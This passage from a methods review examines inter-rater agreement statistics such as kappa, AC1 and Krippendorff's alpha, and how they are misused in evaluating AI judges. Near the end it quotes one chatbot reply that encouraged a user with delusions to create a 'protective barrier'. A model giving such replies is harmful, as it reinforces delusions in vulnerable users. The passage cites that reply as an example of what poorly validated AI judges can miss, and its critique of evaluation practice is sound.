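Supporters of AC1 and G also make the more basic argument that kappa measures association, not agreement. For two categories, kappa's numerator is proportional to the product of the two agreeing cells minus the product of the two disagreeing cells, and the correlation between the raters' labels has the same expression in its numerator. Kappa is therefore zero whenever one rater's label carries no information about the other's, even if the labels match on nine items in ten. On this view, agreement just means that the labels match more often than they differ, so two raters who call nearly everything safe agree, whatever the reason.

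One comparison calculated eleven coefficients for every possible two-by-two table with up to 68 items (1,028,789 tables) and ranked G and AC1 first. For tables with 64 items, it also tested whether each coefficient matched G's statistical conclusion about whether the raters agreed, disagreed or did neither. AC1 never differed from G where G indicated agreement, while kappa differed in about 21% of all the tables.

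The distinction between association and agreement is sound, but the ranking adds little support for AC1. The comparison used G as its benchmark, and G is only raw agreement on a different scale, so coefficients that followed raw agreement did well. Someone who only wants to know how often two raters' labels match can report that percentage directly.

The two sides also use the word "reliability" for different things. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), written by critics of Krippendorff's alpha, cites a published 2013 exchange in which, on the critics' reading, Krippendorff acknowledged that alpha doesn't measure agreement between coders. The critics think this disqualifies alpha, because most researchers understand reliability as agreement corrected for chance. The acknowledgment isn't a problem for someone who understands reliability as the ability to tell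 items apart.

Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, argue for AC2, the weighted form of AC1, which gives partial credit when raters choose nearby scores on an ordered scale. In their invented example, three raters estimate the experience of seven pilots and give 20 scores of 1 and one score of 2. Fleiss's kappa is slightly negative for this team, but higher for a team that disagrees about all seven pilots and whose scores are more spread out. Quarfoot and Levine also had eight experts rate 12 geometry problems on 14 nine-point scales. On the scale for how authentic a problem was, agreement for the same ratings ranged from 0.11 to 0.74, depending on the coefficient.

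They call an index robust if it gives roughly the same value for a fixed level of agreement, however the items are distributed. This is useful for comparing 14 scales on the same problems, where nobody can ensure a good spread on every scale. But the definition also decides the dispute in advance, because kappa is designed to depend on the distribution. The first team of pilot raters may be excellent, but 20 identical scores out of 21 can't show whether they would recognise an experienced pilot.

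### Tests against known answers

The coefficient that performs best in a simulation depends on the benchmark used. Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024) review earlier simulations in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*. AC1 did best on Gwet's benchmark. Grant, Button and Snook used the raters' ability to distinguish true cases from false ones as their benchmark and endorsed kappa and the phi correlation. Xu and Lorber ranked coefficients on three qualitative criteria and put G first and AC1 second. All of these simulations treated the raters as independent, although people who rate the same cases after the same training tend to make correlated decisions.

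An experiment with real raters is more informative. For *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars online. In the hardest trials, the bars differed by a single pixel. The researchers knew the correct answers and had designed the bars so that guesses would fall on the two longest, so raters who agreed by chance should be wrong as often as right. They could therefore estimate chance agreement as twice the share of items on which both raters gave the same wrong answer, and subtract it from raw agreement to get the true reliability. They assembled 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each from 9,950 pairs of judgments, varying the difficulty, the number of categories and the skew.

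| Measure | Average value | Average error | Variance in true reliability explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reliability | 0.56 | – | – |
| Raw agreement | 0.69 | 0.13 | 84% |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 72% |
| S | 0.56 | 0.10 | 69% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | 0.32 | 31% |

AC1 came closest to the true values, and raw agreement best predicted which sessions were more reliable. Kappa did badly at both. When the mix of bars went from an even split to 99 to 1, average kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04, while true reliability stayed at about 0.55. Real chance agreement averaged 13%, but kappa's formula put it at 57%. This is good evidence for Gwet's view that people don't guess on every item.

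The experiment also confirmed that unused categories inflate AC1. As the number of categories increased from two to eight, with the added ones mostly empty, average AC1 rose from 0.47 to 0.66, while true reliability rose only from 0.54 to 0.58.

An important limit of these results is that the raters knew nothing about how common each kind of bar was. They couldn't default to the more common kind when unsure, so their guesses came close to the coin flips in Gwet's model. Zhao and colleagues point out that raters often have such expectations and suggest a follow-up study. Their definition of reliability also gives every item equal weight. Two raters who match on 69% of items, with independent errors that are equally likely in either direction, are each wrong about 19% of the time. If only 1% of items belong to the rare category, about 4% of the items each rater puts in that category belong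 there. As in the previous section, the low kappa reflects this.

### AC1 in AI evaluation

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) report AC1 and PABAK instead of kappa, arguing that kappa collapses when labels are skewed. Their benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, tests whether AI judges favour answers that merely look well cited, and whether telling them to ignore citations makes them miss real differences in quality. Two people checked the pairs of answers. On 200 pairs meant to be equivalent, they agreed 92% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.918.

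Annotators who simply favoured the common label could also have produced that figure. Both annotators called the pair equivalent in 183 cases, agreed on one other pair, and disagreed on 16. If "equivalent" was one of the two labels in each disagreement, annotators who assigned labels at random, at the same rates, would have agreed on about 91% of pairs, which puts kappa at about 0.1 or lower. The check still supports the claim that most of the pairs looked equivalent to both people, but it offers almost no evidence that they would have noticed the same exceptions.

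The benchmark's central result rests on better data. In a second set of 100 pairs, one answer had a complete chain of evidence and the other lacked a step. The annotators agreed on all 100 pairs and preferred the complete answer in 91. Random labels at those rates would match on about 84% of pairs, and the probability that they would match on all 100 is less than one in ten million. Kappa and AC1 would both be 1 here, so the researchers had no need to avoid kappa.

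The same study shows how rarely used categories can affect AC1. For this set combined with another 100 pairs that differed only slightly in quality, agreement was 98% and AC1 was 0.976, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.17. The annotators mostly used two labels, "complete answer better" and "tie", about equally often, which should give a chance agreement of about 0.50. The calculation therefore probably included other categories that they rarely chose. With only two categories, AC1 would be 0.96, so the effect is small here, but it would be larger at lower agreement.

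Replacing kappa with AC1 can also hide the problem that a low kappa indicates. The five AI judges from the previous section who labelled RedCode had a kappa of −0.08, but their AC1 would be 0.83. Judges who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would score 0.84.

A reader can make this comparison for any AC1 if the paper reports the label shares. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, a study of AI harms described on Reddit, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had two researchers check 100 AI-written summaries. After settling their disagreements, the researchers judged 93% of the summaries factual and 96% complete. Two people who answered at random at those rates, without reading anything, would have an expected AC1 of 0.85 for factuality and 0.92 for completeness. On data this skewed, AC1 is evidence of careful reading only if it is clearly higher than these values.

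## Where the verbal labels and the 0.667 and 0.8 cutoffs come from, and whether they hold

Most researchers judge a coefficient by a standard scale, regardless of how often each category occurs. One scale gives kappa a verbal grade such as "moderate" or "substantial". Another treats data as reliable above 0.8 and as good enough for tentative conclusions above 0.667. Neither scale was originally a general test of data quality.

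### Six grades for one example

The best-known verbal labels come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which introduced them to discuss one set of medical data. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had each read the records of 149 Winnipeg patients and 69 New Orleans patients and sorted the patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or absent. They chose the same class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients.

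Landis and Koch proposed several versions of kappa for these data, some stricter than others, and introduced six grades to describe the results consistently. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for this example.

The grades work reasonably well for that purpose. Calculated from the published counts, ordinary kappa is 0.21 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.30 for the New Orleans patients, both "fair". The most lenient version counts neighbouring classes as agreement, which raises kappa to 0.60 and 0.79, or "moderate" and "substantial". Readers can tell from the change in wording that many of the disagreements were only one class apart.

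But the example doesn't show that a kappa of 0.61 is good enough for any particular use. The original investigators wanted to compare the disease in different places, and the grades leave out a difference that is important for that purpose. The Winnipeg neurologist called 84 of the Winnipeg patients certain cases, and the New Orleans neurologist called only 44 of them certain.

### The same value under other names

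The statistician Douglas Altman adapted the scale in 1991, and Bland prints the two versions side by side.

| Landis and Koch | Range of kappa | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Below 0 | No grade |
| Slight | 0.00–0.20 | Poor |
| Fair | 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| Moderate | 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| Substantial | 0.61–0.80 | Good |
| Almost perfect | 0.81–1.00 | Very good |

Bland prefers Altman's wording, partly because "almost perfect" seems too good to be true. A third scale, by Joseph Fleiss, has three grades: poor below 0.40, fair to good up to 0.75, and excellent above that. Depending on the scale, a kappa of 0.78 is substantial, good or excellent, and a kappa of 0.35 is fair or poor, so a researcher who chooses the scale after seeing the result can choose among these labels.

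### Krippendorff's 0.8 and 0.667

Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 cutoff to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and other media. Krippendorff remarked there that correlations between two coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when the coding's reliability is below 0.8. Carletta brought the rule into computational linguistics in 1996, assuming it would work for kappa as well as for alpha.

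The remark makes sense because random coding errors weaken correlations. In the simplest model, if both variables have the same reliability, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by that reliability. A true correlation of 0.5 then appears as 0.4 when reliability is 0.8. With 20 items, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level, so a researcher could easily miss this relationship. With 1,000 items, a correlation of about 0.06 is enough, so the researcher would almost certainly detect it even at a reliability of 0.3. The argument therefore supports a cutoff that depends on the amount of data and the strength of the relationship, rather than a fixed cutoff of 0.8.

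Krippendorff's later rule sets 0.800 as the customary requirement for alpha and 0.667 as the lowest limit for tentative conclusions. Krippendorff proposed the lower limit cautiously from the start, and in 2004 called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". According to *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a page in the manual for the text-analysis program ATLAS.ti, Krippendorff's 2019 edition also advises researchers to be stricter when more is at stake, a condition people often leave out when they quote the numbers.

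The same manual page's rule of thumb for sample size is that each label should occur often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If two raters each use a label for half of the items, they need 20 items. If they each use it for 10% of the items, they need 500, and at 1% they need 50,000. A study that applies the 0.8 cutoff to a few hundred replies, 1% of them unsafe, does not follow this part of the advice.

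### Why one scale can't fit all data

Rearranging Bland's formula from the discussion of prevalence gives the accuracy raters need for each grade. The table assumes that two raters are equally accurate on safe and unsafe replies and make independent errors.

| Lowest kappa for the grade | Accuracy needed if 50% are unsafe | If 10% are unsafe | If 1% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (fair) | 72.4% | 82.0% | 96.5% |
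| 0.4 (moderate) | 81.6% | 90.3% | 98.6% |
| 0.6 (substantial) | 88.7% | 94.9% | 99.4% |
| 0.8 (almost perfect) | 94.7% | 97.9% | 99.8% |

Two raters who are right about 96% of replies would have "almost perfect" agreement on the balanced set, "substantial" agreement at 10% prevalence and "slight" agreement at 1%. The low grade at 1% is fair as a measure of the raters' flags, since most of them are wrong. But a reader who takes it as a measure of the raters' accuracy will wrongly conclude that they are worse than raters who got "moderate" on a balanced set.

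Kappa also depends on the number of categories. Raters who are 85% accurate get a kappa of 0.49 with two equally common categories and 0.69 with ten, if their errors spread evenly over the wrong categories. Some of this difference is justified, because picking the right label out of ten is harder and luck explains less of the agreement. Still, 15% of each rater's labels are wrong in both cases. Someone who only needs an error rate below 10% should reject both sets of labels, even though the first kappa counts as "moderate" and the second as "substantial".

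Applying the same grades to a different coefficient causes a further problem. The three earlier tables with 90% agreement have kappas of 0.80, 0.44 and −0.05, which are substantial, moderate and poor on Landis and Koch's scale. Their AC1 values are 0.80, 0.88 and 0.89, which would be substantial, almost perfect and almost perfect. The raters who never flagged the same reply go from "poor" to "almost perfect" without changing a label, because AC1 assumes less chance agreement when labels are skewed. Landis and Koch wrote their grades for kappa-type statistics and one set of diagnoses, so the grades are not evidence of how good an AC1 of 0.89 is.

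### Random errors and habits

A single cutoff also ignores what kind of errors the raters make. Reidsma and Carletta tested this in 2008 by simulating how researchers train a classifier on labels. They created 3,000 artificial items, each with one feature and one of five roughly equally common labels. They corrupted the labels to imitate a human rater, producing 200 versions with kappas from 0 to 1. For each version, they trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000, scoring it against both the corrupted labels, which are all a researcher normally has, and the true ones.

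When the errors were random, the network learned the real pattern even at very low kappa. It performed better than its test score suggested, because the test counted some of its correct answers as wrong.

The result was different when the simulated rater overused the least common label. The network learned this habit along with the real pattern, and the test counted it as correct because the test labels came from the same rater. Measured performance was higher than real performance when kappa was below about 0.55 if the feature was very strongly related to the labels. For moderate and strong relationships, this threshold was within the range that researchers usually tolerate. For weak ones it could be above 0.8, so a study could pass the strictest common cutoff and still report an inflated result.

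The exact turning points come from a simple artificial task from 2008 and shouldn't be used as new cutoffs, but the mechanism seems just as relevant to AI judges. If a judge tends to label long answers as better, and a researcher uses its labels to both train and test a model, the model can score well by writing long answers. A second judge with the same tendency would not reveal the problem, so testing on labels from a different source is a better safeguard than a higher kappa.

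Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items where two raters disagree and testing whether one rater's labels are related to the other's. A relationship would suggest a pattern that a model could learn. This test can't work with only two categories, such as safe and unsafe, because the raters' labels on those items are always opposites. A researcher would instead have to check whether most disagreements go in one direction, or whether they are concentrated in replies of a certain length, topic or style.

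### Choosing a cutoff for a reason

A better cutoff depends on how much error a study can tolerate and accounts for the uncertainty in the coefficient. Hayes and Krippendorff estimate that uncertainty by resampling the data, or bootstrapping. In their study of 40 newspaper articles, where alpha was 0.76, the raters' scores formed 239 pairs. They drew 239 pairs at random, allowing repeats, calculated alpha, and did this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.71 to 0.81.

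They also found that alpha fell below 0.80 in about 95% of the samples and below 0.70 in only about 1%. A researcher who requires 0.80 should therefore reject these data, and one who requires 0.70 can accept them with little risk. The interval may be somewhat too narrow, because most articles supply six pairs each and those pairs aren't independent.

This is more useful than the common test of whether agreement is better than chance. In an example from Bland, ten observers classified 40 statements from family discussions as those of an adult, a parent or a child. Fleiss's kappa was 0.43, nearly 20 standard errors above zero, so the observers were clearly not guessing. Hayes and Krippendorff consider the test irrelevant to reliability, since labels can be far better than guesses and still contain too many errors to use.

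Gwet's method of probabilistic benchmarking keeps the verbal grades but allows for sampling error. It starts with the highest grade and works down, adding up the probabilities that the true coefficient lies in each band until the total reaches a chosen level, usually 95%. For the Derbyshire schoolchildren's answers about smoking, kappa was 0.80 with a standard error of 0.067. The probability that the true value is above 0.8 is only about one half, but the probability that it is above 0.6 is more than 99%, so the grade is "substantial".

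That prevents a high grade from resulting from a lucky sample, but it can't correct the scale itself. Given enough items, it would still grade the random raters from the previous section, whose AC1 was 0.78, as "substantial" with near certainty.

The other part of the problem is working out which value of the coefficient corresponds to a tolerable error. Beckler and colleagues did this in 2018 for people who time events in videos. They simulated evaluators with known errors, found the worst error that could occur at each value of alpha, and chose a cutoff that kept this error acceptable. One of their real evaluators failed despite an alpha above 0.9.

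For two categories, you can do the calculation by hand. The next table compares two possible requirements for raters whose errors are independent. The middle column is for the raters from the discussion of prevalence, who mislabel 5% of safe replies and 5% of unsafe ones. In the last column, each rater flags 95% of unsafe replies, and 10% of each rater's flags are wrong.

| Truly unsafe replies | Kappa if 5% of all labels are wrong | Kappa if 10% of flags are wrong |
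|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.85 |

As unsafe replies become rarer, the cutoff falls sharply for a researcher who needs most labels to be right and rises for one who plans to act on each flag. At 1% prevalence, the first could accept a kappa of 0.14, while the second should require about 0.85. The estimate of prevalence and the assumption about errors behind these figures may both be wrong, but the researcher has to state them, so readers can disagree with them.

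### Grading AI judges on replies to users with psychosis

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, used the verbal grades for a task where errors could cause harm. They used published case descriptions to write 16 messages from imaginary users with delusions or hallucinations, then collected four chatbots' replies to each. Two people answered seven yes/no questions about each of the 64 replies, such as whether it validated the delusion or failed to suggest professional help, and then settled their disagreements. The researchers compared the agreed answers with those of three AI judges and with the judges' majority vote.

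| Judge | Kappa | Landis and Koch's grade | Under Krippendorff's cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | Substantial | Tentative conclusions only |
| Majority of the three | 0.74 | Substantial | Tentative conclusions only |
| Qwen | 0.68 | Substantial | Tentative conclusions only |
| Kimi K2 | 0.56 | Moderate | Reject |

Reese and colleagues conclude that AI judges align closely with the human consensus and could be a viable way to evaluate such replies at scale. By Krippendorff's cutoffs, which were meant for alpha, the same numbers would warrant more caution. Even the verbal labels can be inconsistent near the boundary between two grades. Reese and colleagues describe the kappa of 0.80 between the two human raters as "substantial" in one place and "almost perfect" in another.

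A larger problem is that each overall kappa pools seven different questions. Suppose the right answer to one question is "yes" for 90% of replies and the right answer to another is "no" for 90%. Two raters who answer at random at those rates will agree 82% of the time, like the idle raters in the first section. Their kappa is 0 on each question, but pooling the questions means each rater says "yes" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.64, or "substantial". The separate kappas are better evidence, because the amount that pooling raised the judges' scores depends on how much the label shares differed between questions.

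Those ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Gemini matched the human consensus perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, which Reese and colleagues consider arguably the most important and least ambiguous question. The majority vote reached only 0.34 on whether a reply encouraged or embellished the delusion. In one such reply, a chatbot told a user who claimed magical powers and feared attack to consider creating "a protective barrier", physical or metaphysical. A team that relied on the overall grade of "substantial" might use the judges to screen for such replies, even though the judges agreed least with people on that question.

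The separate figures are also uncertain. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, Bland's formula for the standard error would give 0.34 a 95% interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.57, which covers three of Landis and Koch's grades. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the 64 replies answer only 16 different messages. Reese and colleagues ran each judge 25 times and averaged the results, which reduces random variation in the judge's answers but adds no new replies. Even perfect agreement on 64 independent replies would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of almost 5%.
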